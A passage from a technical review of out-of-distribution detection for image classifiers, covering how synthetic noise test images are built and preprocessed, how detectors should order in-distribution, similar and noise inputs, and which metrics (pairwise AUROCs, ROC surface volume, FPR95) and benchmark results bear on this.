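Shrinking an image has a similar effect. Krumpl and colleagues use photographs of up to 1,024 pixels a side, and they resize every image to 256 by 256 pixels before cropping it to 224 by 224. If uniform noise started at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and resizing averaged each 4 by 4 block, its standard deviation would fall from 0.289 to 0.072. Rademacher noise would no longer be binary, since averaging just 2 by 2 pixels leaves only one value in eight at 0 or 1 and moves the others to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Resizing that copies single pixels avoids this. Enlarging a small noise image produces smooth or blocky patches.

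File compression also affects the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues save their synthetic images in the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photographs, most of which are JPEGs, so a detector cannot separate noise from photographs by file type. But JPEG discards fine detail and often stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Noise with independent pixels loses more than a photograph does because it has far more fine detail. JPEG may also change values that were exactly 0 or 1, which a lossless format such as PNG would preserve.

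The last step is usually normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), for example, standardises images this way. If the mean and standard deviation come from the training set, noise and photographs undergo the same change, so the differences between them remain. Computing them separately for each image makes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 practically the same input as noise with 0.2, and a black image causes a division by zero.

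Noise can also have the wrong range if it is inserted at the wrong stage of preprocessing. Suppose normalisation maps pixel values from 0–1 to between −2 and 2. If standard Gaussian noise is fed directly to the network, about 5% of its values fall outside the range any image file could produce. Feeding 0–255 noise to a network that expects 0–1 is a far larger error. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, scaling up almost any input far enough pushes the predicted probability of one class towards 1. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their values are bounded. Noise with the wrong range can exceed those bounds, and the test then measures the network's response to large values instead of missing structure. The simplest safeguard is to compare the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the noise and ID images as they enter the network.

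### Simple images that are not noise

Benchmarks often group noise with images that are merely simple. NINCO, the hand-checked ImageNet test set, comes with 17 synthetic types. Four are noise with independent pixels, and five are smoothed noise or blobs. The other eight are black, white, grey, a single random colour, two kinds of three-colour image, and horizontal or vertical stripes. Some of these eight are also random, but much less so. A random single-colour image uses three random numbers, compared with 3,072 for a small image of uniform noise. Detectors can fail on noise and simple images for different reasons, and some generative models assign higher likelihood to flat images than to real ones.

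The number of images in a noise set can also overstate how many distinct inputs it tests. The NINCO set has 400 black images that are identical once resized, so a detector accepts either all of them or none. In the results that Bitterwolf and colleagues highlight for three networks and four detectors, every false positive rate on the all-black and all-white images is 0% or 100%.

ICONIC-444 mixes more kinds of image, with 500 of each:

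| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise with independent pixels | Uniform, Gaussian, Rademacher, permuted pixels |
| Smoothed noise | Three versions of smoothed uniform noise, smoothed permuted pixels, blobs |
| One colour | Black, white, red, green, blue, random colour |
| Stripes | Three colours, horizontal, vertical |
| Shapes on blue | Triangle, quadrangle, pentagon, octagon, ellipse |
| Altered photographs | Shuffled colour channels |

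Krumpl and colleagues count 25 types, 16 of them from earlier work, but name only 15 of those 16. The total is right if each shape counts separately. Their list omits two NINCO types, shades of grey and a second three-colour image. Neither is noise, so noise probably makes up nine of the 25 types. A detector that accepted all uniform, Gaussian, Rademacher and permuted images and rejected the rest would have a false positive rate of only 16% on the whole group. The black, white, red, green and blue images make up a fifth of the group but include only five different pictures.

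Some types of test image are designed to resemble the food photographs. Their shapes lie on a blue background like that of the sorting machine, and the shapes' random colours have extra red and less blue, which makes them yellowish or brown. These images test whether a warm-coloured object on a blue background is enough for a detector to treat an image as in-distribution.

The shuffled photographs are closer still to the ID images. They keep every outline and texture and change only which channel supplies red, green and blue. Swapping red and green even leaves the background mostly blue. This helps explain why the shuffled photographs lie close to real wheat in the network's feature space. They are structurally similar inputs, whatever the group is called. Three channels can be ordered in only six ways, one of which is the original. Unless the program excludes that order, about 83 of the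 500 images are unaltered ID photographs, which a good detector should accept.

### A pass mark instead of an average

Bitterwolf and colleagues call their 17 types "OOD unit-tests", after the small checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. The images are easy cases that any good detector should reject, and they don't represent the variety of inputs a classifier will meet, so an average over them is not very informative. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%, which means it accepts more than 40 of the 400 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failed tests next to the results on photographs. A strong detector should fail none, but many that do well on photographs fail several.

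The synthetic tests are kept separate from the NINCO photographs because an average can hide a complete failure. A detector that accepts every black image and rejects all other synthetic images has an average false positive rate of 5.9% over the 17 synthetic tests. If the average also included the 64 classes of NINCO photographs, black images would add only 1.2 percentage points. Similar tests are also worth keeping, because some detectors mostly pass the test with random single colours but fail completely on black.

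The 10% limit is a suggestion, and users can set their own. A detector near the limit can pass or fail by chance. If it truly accepts 10% of a noise type, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The number of failures also depends on which tests are in the set. Black, white, grey and single-colour images are all flat, so one weakness can produce four failures. Listing the rate for each test avoids both problems.

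### Whether noise matters in practice

The usual defense of testing a wheat sorter on uniform noise is that cameras fail and transmission errors corrupt data, even if the sorter would never photograph such noise.

This reply is strongest for images that are not noise. When Bitterwolf and colleagues discuss particular inputs, they link camera malfunction and occlusion to black, white and grey images. A covered lens gives black and severe overexposure gives white. It is harder to name a fault that makes every pixel independent of its neighbours. Scrambled data read as raw pixel values could come close to uniform noise, but many transmission errors damage only part of a picture, and a noisy sensor adds grain to an object that is still visible. Krumpl and colleagues imitate sensor noise in a separate experiment by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.1 to their images.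 OOD detection generally got worse as the noise increased, which a test on pure noise would not have measured.

The other reason for testing on noise is that a low score should imply some recognisable content, which holds regardless of how often noise occurs. That does not make noise a good substitute for other OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier with noise-distorted images as example outliers, it quickly memorised their statistical pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input.

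Tuning a detector on noise gives mixed results. Mondal and colleagues tested a detector with three adjustable settings on a CIFAR-10 network. When they chose the settings using Gaussian noise, its average AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 0.718, compared with 0.862 when they chose them by holding out some of the training classes. For a simpler detector with one setting on an ImageNet network, tuning on noise gave the best results on four of five OOD sets. The standard deviation of the noise also affected the results considerably. A detector tuned or trained on noise needs test noise made with a different recipe, to avoid the problem described earlier with ODIN.

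## Which order to expect and how to measure it

The intended order is wheat with the lowest uncertainty, then rye, then noise. A detector has to score rye and noise above wheat, because otherwise it cannot reject them without also rejecting wheat. It is less clear that noise should score above rye, since a system that rejects both makes no error whichever scores higher.

### The case for the intended order

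The usual argument is that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use this idea to motivate SNGP, a network whose output layer takes account of the distance to the training examples. They treat prediction as a game between a model and nature. The training data covers only part of the input space, and elsewhere the labels could follow any rule, so a cautious model minimises its loss under the worst possible rule. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the input belongs to the training domain and there are $K$ classes, the best strategy for several common losses is

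$$p(y\mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{ID}}(y\mid x) + \bigl(1-\pi(x)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Inside the training domain the model predicts what it has learned, and outside it gives every class the same probability.

This strategy needs an estimate of $\pi(x)$, which, they argue, requires a good notion of how far $x$ lies from the training data. They call a model distance-aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as the entropy or variance of its predictions, depends only on that distance:

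$$u(x) = v\bigl(d(x)\bigr), \qquad d(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

Here $x'$ is a random training input and $v$ is an increasing function. Their standard example is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. With a suitable kernel, its variance rises towards 1 as the input moves away from those examples. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on the input's distance from the boundary between classes, and an input can be far from both that boundary and all the training data. The extended version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), treats the two distances as equally important measures of uncertainty.

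If rye lies closer to wheat than noise does, a distance-aware detector produces the intended order.

### Which distance?

Whether rye is closer depends on how we define distance. Liu, Lin and colleagues ask for a "meaningful" distance, such as similarity in meaning between two sentences, and warn against comparing pixels. In their formula, the average squared distance to the training images equals the squared distance to the mean image plus a constant, so comparing pixels would make the blurred average of the whole training set the closest possible input.

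Suppose each pixel value in the training set has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The average squared distance per pixel value from a training image is 0.125 for a new photograph and 0.146 for uniform noise, but only 0.065 for Gaussian noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A detector that scored images by pixel distance would rate this Gaussian noise as more typical than real photographs.

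*Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) instead uses the distance to the nearest training point and allows that distance to follow the shape of the data. To measure distance awareness, it samples directions and reports the share in which uncertainty rises with distance from that point. This test is local, so a detector could do well on it and still score noise below rye.

A distance in a network's feature space also depends on which feature directions it includes. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet classifiers using only the directions that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD set. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But no single distance was best for every OOD set. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the images in Textures and iNaturalist considerably harder to detect.

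Distance alone may not determine which input should get more uncertainty, even if everyone agrees on how to measure it. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty usually grows with distance in regression, where the model predicts a number, but an input that continues a visible trend in the data should usually get less uncertainty than one equally far away at right angles to the trend. The paper also expresses doubt that the rules for regression apply directly to epistemic uncertainty in classification, and suggests that they fit disagreement between logits better.

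The game against nature doesn't determine the order either. If $\pi(x)$ is zero for both rye and noise, the best strategy is to give all 12 wheat varieties equal probability for each input, so both tie at maximum uncertainty. Distance helps to decide whether an input lies outside the training domain, but the argument gives no reason to raise the score further as the input moves farther outside it.

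### What detection alone requires

The theory of hypothesis testing gives a more direct answer. Suppose ID inputs have density $p_{\text{id}}$ and OOD inputs have density $p_{\text{ood}}$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most OOD inputs at any fixed rate of false alarms uses the likelihood ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

and rejects $x$ if the ratio is above a threshold. The same ratio therefore gives the highest possible AUROC. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also derive it from Bayes' rule. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, then

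$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}}$$

This probability rises with $r(x)$, so both approaches rank inputs in the same way.

Now suppose that neither rye nor noise can occur in the ID data, and that the OOD data contains both. The denominator is then zero for both, so both ratios are infinite. Any detector that scores both above all wheat images has an AUROC of 1 on both and accepts neither at a suitable threshold, however it ranks rye against noise. If the assumed OOD data contains only rye, the ratio for noise is 0/0, which is undefined. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends an OOD distribution that covers the whole input space, so that the score is defined for any input.

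In practice, the ID density may be tiny instead of zero. The ratio then sets an order, which depends on the OOD inputs the designer expects. For example, 2% of wheat photographs might look like rye, and 0.02% might look like noise because of a faulty sensor. If half of the OOD inputs are rye and half are noise, the ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25 for a rye-like image and 0.5/0.0002 = 2,500 for a noise-like one, so noise should score higher. If 99.9% of the OOD inputs are rye, the ratios for the same images and training data are about 50 and 5, so rye should score higher.

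If $p_{\text{ood}}$ is constant, the ratio ranks inputs only by how improbable they are under the ID distribution. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier trained to tell ID data from uniform noise would rank them the same way, so a constant is not a neutral choice. They see little reason to expect such a classifier to be informative about images from other classes.

### Other tasks call for other scores

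Researchers also use uncertainty scores for purposes other than OOD detection, but these uses don't settle which order to expect. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared four tasks and found that each has a different best score.

In selective prediction, a model declines to answer on some inputs so that it makes fewer errors on the rest. The best score is its expected loss on the input, $T^*(x)$. Part of that loss, $A^*(x)$, is unavoidable even for the best possible predictor. The remainder is the regret:

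$$E^*(x) = T^*(x) - A^*(x)$$

In the regret task, the model should decline where this avoidable part is large. In active learning, the model selects unlabelled inputs for people to label. The best single choice is the input whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error over all inputs. OOD detection uses the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the labels or the model's loss.

Two images illustrate the difference between loss and regret. People label one a cat half the time and a dog half the time, and the model predicts the same split. The expected log loss is 0.69, all of it unavoidable, so the regret is zero. The other image is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so both loss and regret are 0.60. Selective prediction should reject the ambiguous image first, while the regret task should start with the clear cat.

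Paplhám and colleagues also built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they could calculate every best score exactly. When each score selected 20% of the inputs, the scores for selective prediction and OOD detection both selected at most 1% of the inputs that either selected.

To test whether this matters for real methods, they compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, using the same type of network and three training runs for each. Calculating regret requires the true label probabilities, which ordinary data sets lack, so they used CIFAR-10H. It has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images, and they treated the label frequencies as the true probabilities. They used CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far-OOD sets. The tests included no noise. The table gives the rank correlation between the tasks' orderings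 of the 14 methods, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Regret and near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Regret and far-OOD detection | 0.04 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 |
| Near-OOD detection and active learning | 0.34 |
| Far-OOD detection and active learning | 0.35 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 |
| Near-OOD and far-OOD detection | 0.92 |

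An ensemble of five networks ranked first for near-OOD detection but eighth for regret. SNGP, the method built around distance awareness, ranked third for regret and twelfth for near-OOD detection. With only 14 methods, a correlation must reach about 0.54 to differ clearly from zero, so the gap between 0.18 and 0.35 means little. Separate runs of the same task correlated at 0.82 to 0.99, so random variation in training doesn't explain why the tasks rank the methods differently.

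Regret and OOD detection are sometimes more strongly correlated than this. On a data set for estimating ages from faces, the correlation was 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs. The close match between regret and selective prediction on CIFAR-10H also depends on the data. Most of the loss there was avoidable, so total loss and regret ranked the images almost identically.

Other benchmarks also found that the best method depends on the task. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 19 methods and found that a Mahalanobis detector was best at recognising corrupted images, but its scores did not correlate with human disagreement about labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2026) found that mutual information was best for OOD detection, but a measure that counts only disagreement about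 the top class did better in active learning.

Methods that are good at near-OOD detection also tend to be good at far-OOD detection, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two. This correlation doesn't imply that they score far-OOD inputs above near-OOD ones.

### What regret could mean for noise

Regret cannot justify putting noise at the top, because a noise image has no true label. Suppose people were forced to label noise anyway and picked each of the ten digits equally often. A classifier that gave every digit a probability of 10% would then have zero regret, because no predictor could do better, and all its uncertainty would be aleatoric. Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise. A classifier that gave one digit 91% and each of the others 1% would have a regret of about 1.85 under log loss. An accurate estimate of regret would therefore be low for noise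 whenever the classifier's probabilities were close to uniform.

Adding "none of these" as the correct answer makes rye and noise tie, because the classifier cannot give that answer and so its log loss is infinite on both.

The remaining option is to leave regret undefined outside the known classes. Paplhám and colleagues in effect do this with the face data. They chose drawings, dolls and animals as near-OOD images because nobody can estimate an apparent age from them, and they use these images only to test detection.

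### Requirements and design choices

An OOD detector must therefore score both OOD classes above ID data, but the order between those two classes is a design choice. The requirement to score OOD inputs above ID data applies specifically to detection. A selective prediction system should reject a wheat kernel that could equally well belong to either of two varieties, even though the kernel is in-distribution.

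Giving noise the highest scores can be useful in practice. The operator of a sorting machine could set two thresholds, send images with middling scores to a person who can recognise rye, and treat very high scores as a camera fault. But someone who reviews rejected images from the highest score down may prefer to see the similar inputs first. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues suggest that similar inputs may be more dangerous, such as when a diagnosis system mistakes a new disease for a known one and doctors choose the wrong treatment.

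The full order is a fair test of a detector if its designers say that its score measures distance and specify which distance beforehand. If noise then scores below structurally similar inputs, as it does for some real detectors, the score doesn't measure what they intended. The detector may still reject both kinds of input well.

### Three pairwise AUROCs and one triple

Three classes form three pairs, and each pair has its own AUROC. With $I$, $S$ and $N$ for a random ID, similar and noise input, the AUROC of noise over similar inputs is

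$$A_{N>S} = P\bigl(u(N) > u(S)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\bigl(u(N) = u(S)\bigr)$$

The AUROCs of similar inputs over ID and of noise over ID have the same form and measure detection. $A_{N>S}$ measures only the order between the OOD classes. A value near 0.5 means neither class tends to score higher, and a value near 0 means noise almost always scores lower than similar inputs.

A single number can also describe the whole order:

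$$V = P\bigl(u(I) < u(S) < u(N)\bigr)$$

This is the probability that one random input from each class falls in the intended order. Medical statisticians call it the volume under the ROC surface and use it for tests whose scores should rise from healthy people to those with mild and then advanced disease. *Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (2018) gives its value as 1 if the test separates the groups perfectly in the right order, and 1/6 if their distributions are identical, because three scores can fall in six equally likely orders. Ties need partial credit, which is one half if two neighbouring classes tie and the other is in its place, and one sixth if all three tie. Without partial credit, a detector that gave every input the same score would get 0 instead of 1/6.

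Consider a small example with four images per class:

| Class | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.300 |
| Similar | 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.463 |
| Noise | 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.375 |

Each pair of classes allows 16 comparisons. The similar scores exceed 2, 3, 3 and 4 of the ID scores, so the AUROC of similar over ID is 12/16 = 0.75. The noise scores exceed 1, 3, 3 and 3 of the ID scores, so the AUROC of noise over ID is 10/16 = 0.625. The noise scores exceed 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the similar scores, so the AUROC of noise over similar is 6/16 = 0.375. The detector separates each OOD class from ID data better than chance, but noise tends to score below the similar inputs.

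There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples. To count those in the intended order, we find the similar scores below each noise score and count the ID scores below each of these similar scores. The similar scores 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 are below the noise score of 0.55 and have 2, 3 and 3 ID scores below them, which makes 8 triples. The noise scores 0.45 and 0.35 add 5 and 2, and 0.15 adds none. The total is 15, so $V$ = 15/64, or about 0.23.

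That is above the chance value of 0.17, even though noise and similar inputs are in the wrong order. $V$ also increases when a detector scores both OOD classes above ID, and this can outweigh a wrong order between them. In the example, 22 triples have the order ID, noise, similar, compared with 15 in the intended order. Conversely, a perfect detector could have a $V$ of 0 if all noise scored below all similar inputs. $V$ is therefore only useful alongside the three AUROCs.

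### How averages mislead

Class means are sensitive to a few extreme scores. If the highest noise score in the example were 0.95 instead of 0.55, the mean for noise would rise to 0.475, just above the 0.463 for similar inputs. The means would then be in the intended order, but the AUROC of noise over similar inputs would still be only 7/16, or 0.44.

Means also depend on the scale of the score. In this modified example, taking the square root of every score and of the threshold changes no ranking or rejection decision, but the mean becomes 0.656 for noise and 0.669 for similar inputs, which reverses their order. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC on every possible pair of distributions only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also have the same false positive rates. $V$ also depends only on ranks, and *Bayesian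 ROC surface estimation under verification bias* (2018) uses this to estimate $V$ without knowing the right scale for a medical test.

Pooling the OOD classes causes a different problem, because the pooled AUROC is an average of the separate ones, weighted by the number of images in each class. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55 on similar inputs and 0.99 on noise has a pooled AUROC of 0.946 if the test set contains nine noise images for every similar one, but 0.77 if it contains equal numbers. Since noise images are very easy to produce, their number in a test set is fairly arbitrary.

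Reporting both AUROCs against ID avoids this, but they don't determine the AUROC between the OOD classes. An AUROC against ID depends only on which ID scores each OOD score exceeds. In the original example, three noise scores and two similar scores lie between the ID scores 0.3 and 0.6, and they can move within that gap without changing the AUROCs against ID, which stay at 0.75 and 0.625. If the three noise scores become 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58, the AUROC of noise over similar rises from 0.375 to 0.5625. If they all move to between 0.3 and 0.4 instead, it falls to 0.1875.

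This also limits what the CIFAR-10H comparison can show about order. For 12 of the 14 methods, the AUROC was higher on the far-OOD sets than on CIFAR-100, as designers would expect. This result is compatible with far-OOD images usually scoring above CIFAR-100 images, but confirming that would require comparing the two directly.

The three AUROCs can be cyclic, as with nontransitive dice, so that no ordering of the classes agrees with all of them. For example, if the ID scores are 1, 6 and 8, the similar scores are 2, 4 and 9, and the noise scores are 3, 5 and 7, then similar inputs score higher than ID inputs in five of nine comparisons, noise scores higher than similar inputs in five of nine, and ID inputs score higher than noise in five of nine.

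### Error rates at a threshold

AUROC and $V$ use all the scores, but a deployed system uses one threshold. The FPR95 and FPR99 thresholds come from the ID data, so each is the same for both OOD classes, and a tester can directly compare how much similar material and how much noise the detector accepts.

The four ID images in the example are too few to set a 95% threshold, but they show how the comparison between similar and noise images can change with the threshold. A threshold just above 0.3 accepts three of the four ID images, one similar image and one noise image. A threshold just above 0.6 accepts all the ID images, three similar images and all four noise images. The detector therefore performs equally well on both OOD classes at the stricter threshold, but worse on noise at the looser one.

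Papers also use the name "FPR95" for a different quantity. Paplhám and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. The threshold therefore depends on the OOD set, and structurally similar inputs and noise would each need a separate one.

### Bootstrap intervals

All these numbers vary with the choice of test images, and a bootstrap estimates by how much. The tester draws a new sample from each class, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and recalculates every measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each measure form an interval. Both AUROCs against ID should use the same resampled ID images in each repetition, because an unusual ID sample shifts both.

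In the four-image example, the AUROC of 0.375 has a standard error of about 0.23, so the scores are no real evidence that noise ranks below similar inputs. With 500 images in each class, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018. *Jackknife Empirical Likelihood Method for U Statistics Based on Multivariate Samples* (2024) gives other intervals for $V$ that don't assume a particular shape for the scores.

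The bootstrap fails when a detector makes no errors. If the detector rejects all 500 noise images, every resample also has a false positive rate of 0%, and the confidence interval has zero width. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, the upper 95% limit for zero errors in 500 independent trials.

The interval also covers only the variation that the resampling imitates. Resampling images from nine noise recipes estimates the uncertainty for more images from those nine, but provides little information about a tenth. For similar inputs, resampling whole classes instead of single images shows how much the result depends on the classes chosen. Neither procedure captures differences between training runs, so a claim about a method needs several trained networks. In the CIFAR-10H comparison, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.021 for the median method on every task,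 but three runs give only a rough estimate.

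## How classifier-based detectors score the three classes

Two studies have run many detectors on both structurally similar and synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers in 2023, and Krumpl and colleagues tested food classifiers in 2026. The older study's models are no longer current, but only that study reports a separate result for each type of noise.

### Photographs and noise on ImageNet

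Bitterwolf and colleagues applied eleven scores to each of 26 existing ImageNet-1K classifiers, 14 of them pretrained on more data. For photographs, they report the average FPR95 over the 64 NINCO classes, so every class counts equally.

The best combination was a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the Mahalanobis distance. It accepted 27.5% of the photographs, compared with 51.9% for the same network's maximum softmax probability. It accepted no images in the seven synthetic tests highlighted in the study, which include Rademacher noise and smoothed noise. Results varied widely between classes of photograph. The detector rejected every sweet pea and gramophone, but it accepted 84% of donuts, which the network confused with bagels, and 91% of cat-faced spiders.

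The same distance behaved very differently on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The table gives the share of images accepted, in percent.

| Network | Score | NINCO photographs | Rademacher noise | Smoothed noise | Black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 51.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 27.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 47.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
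| | Mahalanobis | 49.6 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Softmax | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 65.8 | 100.0 | 27.5 | 100.0 |

Tests on photographs alone give no reason to prefer either score for the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, because the two are nearly tied. On Rademacher noise, however, one score accepts every input and the other rejects them all.

The Mahalanobis distance was one of three feature-based scores that each failed several synthetic tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. Another was ViM, which measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features and adds this amount to the classifier's output as an extra logit. The third was the relative Mahalanobis distance,

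$$u_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - d_0(x)$$

where $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$ and $d_0$ is the squared distance to the mean of all training features, using a covariance that ignores the classes. The subtraction is meant to improve the detection of near-OOD inputs, and on the NINCO photographs this score was the best or close to the best for most networks. It may also cancel the large distances that make an unusual input stand out. On a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, the ordinary distance rejected every black image and the relative distance accepted them all. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the ordinary distance fails on many networks too.

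A simpler feature-based score, the cosine similarity between an input's features and the nearest class mean, failed several tests on only seven networks. It also beat the softmax score on photographs for most of them.

### Results by noise recipe

The pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis distance failed four tests, but three of those used solid black, white and grey images. The results for independent-pixel noise show how much depends on the recipe. This table again gives the percentage of images accepted, out of 400 per type. BiT is a large residual network, and DeiT3 is a vision transformer with a different training procedure.

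| Network | Score | Gaussian | Rademacher | Permuted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 48.2 | 51.7 | 81.0 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| | Mahalanobis | 0.8 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K only | Softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.8 |
| | Mahalanobis | 19.0 | 0.5 | 22.8 |
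| DeiT3, ImageNet-1K only | Softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.2 | 99.8 | 6.8 |

With BiT, the softmax score accepts about half of the Gaussian and Rademacher images, while the Mahalanobis distance rejects them all, which is the reverse of the ConvNeXt result. So neither score reliably detects noise on every network.

With the softmax score, all four networks accepted permuted photographs more often than Gaussian or Rademacher noise. The networks may have been reacting partly to the photographs' colours, which shuffling preserves. But with the Mahalanobis distance, DeiT3 accepted almost all the Gaussian and Rademacher noise and rejected most of the permuted photographs. A test with only one kind of input could therefore have made either DeiT3 detector look better, depending on the kind used.

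### Results on ICONIC-444

Krumpl and colleagues trained two small network architectures, the convolutional ResNet18 and a compact transformer, on each of their four food tasks with three random seeds. They combined the resulting 24 networks with 22 detection methods. The networks classify the known foods well, with average accuracies between 93% and 96%.

The best method was GRAM, which records how strongly pairs of feature channels respond together at several layers and measures how far a new input falls outside the range seen in training. KNN uses the distance from an input to its nearest neighbours among the training features. ReAct computes the energy score after capping unusually large features, and RankFeat computes it after removing the strongest component of the features. The results are averages over all 24 networks.

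| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | AUROC, extreme | AUROC, synthetic | FPR99, near | FPR99, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.881 | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 54.6% | 2.4% |
| ViM | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 66.8% | 23.9% |
| KNN | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 65.5% | 35.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.823 | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.897 | 68.3% | 32.5% |
| ReAct | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.813 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
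| Softmax | 0.799 | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.777 | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.847 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 78.7% | 68.9% |
| RankFeat | 0.505 | 0.537 | 0.359 | 0.361 | 97.7% | 97.2% |

The top four methods separate synthetic images from ID images more easily than they separate other foods from ID images, but the reverse is true for energy. 12 of the 22 methods have a lower average AUROC on synthetic images than on near-OOD images, although benchmark designers usually expect the opposite.

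That count needs some caution. The gap is more than 0.05 for eight of the twelve methods, but only about 0.02 for the softmax score. Several methods also compute their scores from the same logits, so the twelve results are not independent. For some methods, performance also varies widely around the average from one network to another. The standard deviation of energy's AUROC on synthetic images is 0.26, compared with 0.001 for GRAM.

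Energy's problem also extends beyond noise. Its AUROC is higher for glass and stones than for other foods, but drops sharply for public photographs of plants, scenes and textures. Energy separates these photographs from ID images no better than it separates synthetic images from ID images.

### When AUROC and error rates disagree

The error rates show the opposite pattern. At the 99% threshold, all 22 methods accept a smaller share of synthetic images than of near-OOD images. At the 95% threshold, all but RankFeat do.

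Both results can be true because AUROC also depends on how low the accepted images score. Energy accepts 59.8% of near-OOD images at the 95% threshold. Each rejected image scores above at least 95% of ID images, so the rejected 40.2% contribute between 0.382 and 0.402 to the AUROC of 0.776. The accepted images contribute the rest, and dividing it by 0.598 shows that an accepted near-OOD image outscores between 63% and 66% of ID images on average. For synthetic images, the same calculation gives only 43% to 47%.

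Energy accepts somewhat fewer synthetic images, but those it accepts receive more confident scores than typical food images from the training classes. A threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject more than half of the food images from those classes.

AUROC can also make a detector look safer than it is. OpenMax, which estimates the probability of an extra "unknown" class, has an AUROC of 0.932 on synthetic images, close to KNN's 0.940. But at the 99% threshold, OpenMax accepts 64.3% of these images and KNN accepts 35.1%.

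### The hardest similar classes

GRAM nearly solves the synthetic test but still accepts more than half of the near-OOD images at the 99% threshold. Among the hardest classes that Krumpl and colleagues name for the almond task with ResNet18, GRAM accepted 93.4% of rye flakes and 79.4% of blanched peanuts as almond products at the looser 95% threshold.

Some non-food objects were just as difficult. The detector accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts, which a person would easily tell from almonds. It also accepted 31.6% of one class of glass shards, often because they were shaped like almond shells. The average FPR95 on non-food objects, 19.8% over all tasks and networks, doesn't show that the detector almost always misses one class.

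As the researchers reduced the number of training images for the almond task, detection of other foods and non-food objects deteriorated early, while detection of synthetic images did not deteriorate until far fewer images were left. A good result on noise is therefore weak evidence that a network has had enough training data to recognise unfamiliar food.

### How much noise is hidden in "synthetic"?

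Krumpl and colleagues report only the average over all 25 synthetic types, about nine of which are noise. Some of these averages are extreme enough to put bounds on the score for noise alone.

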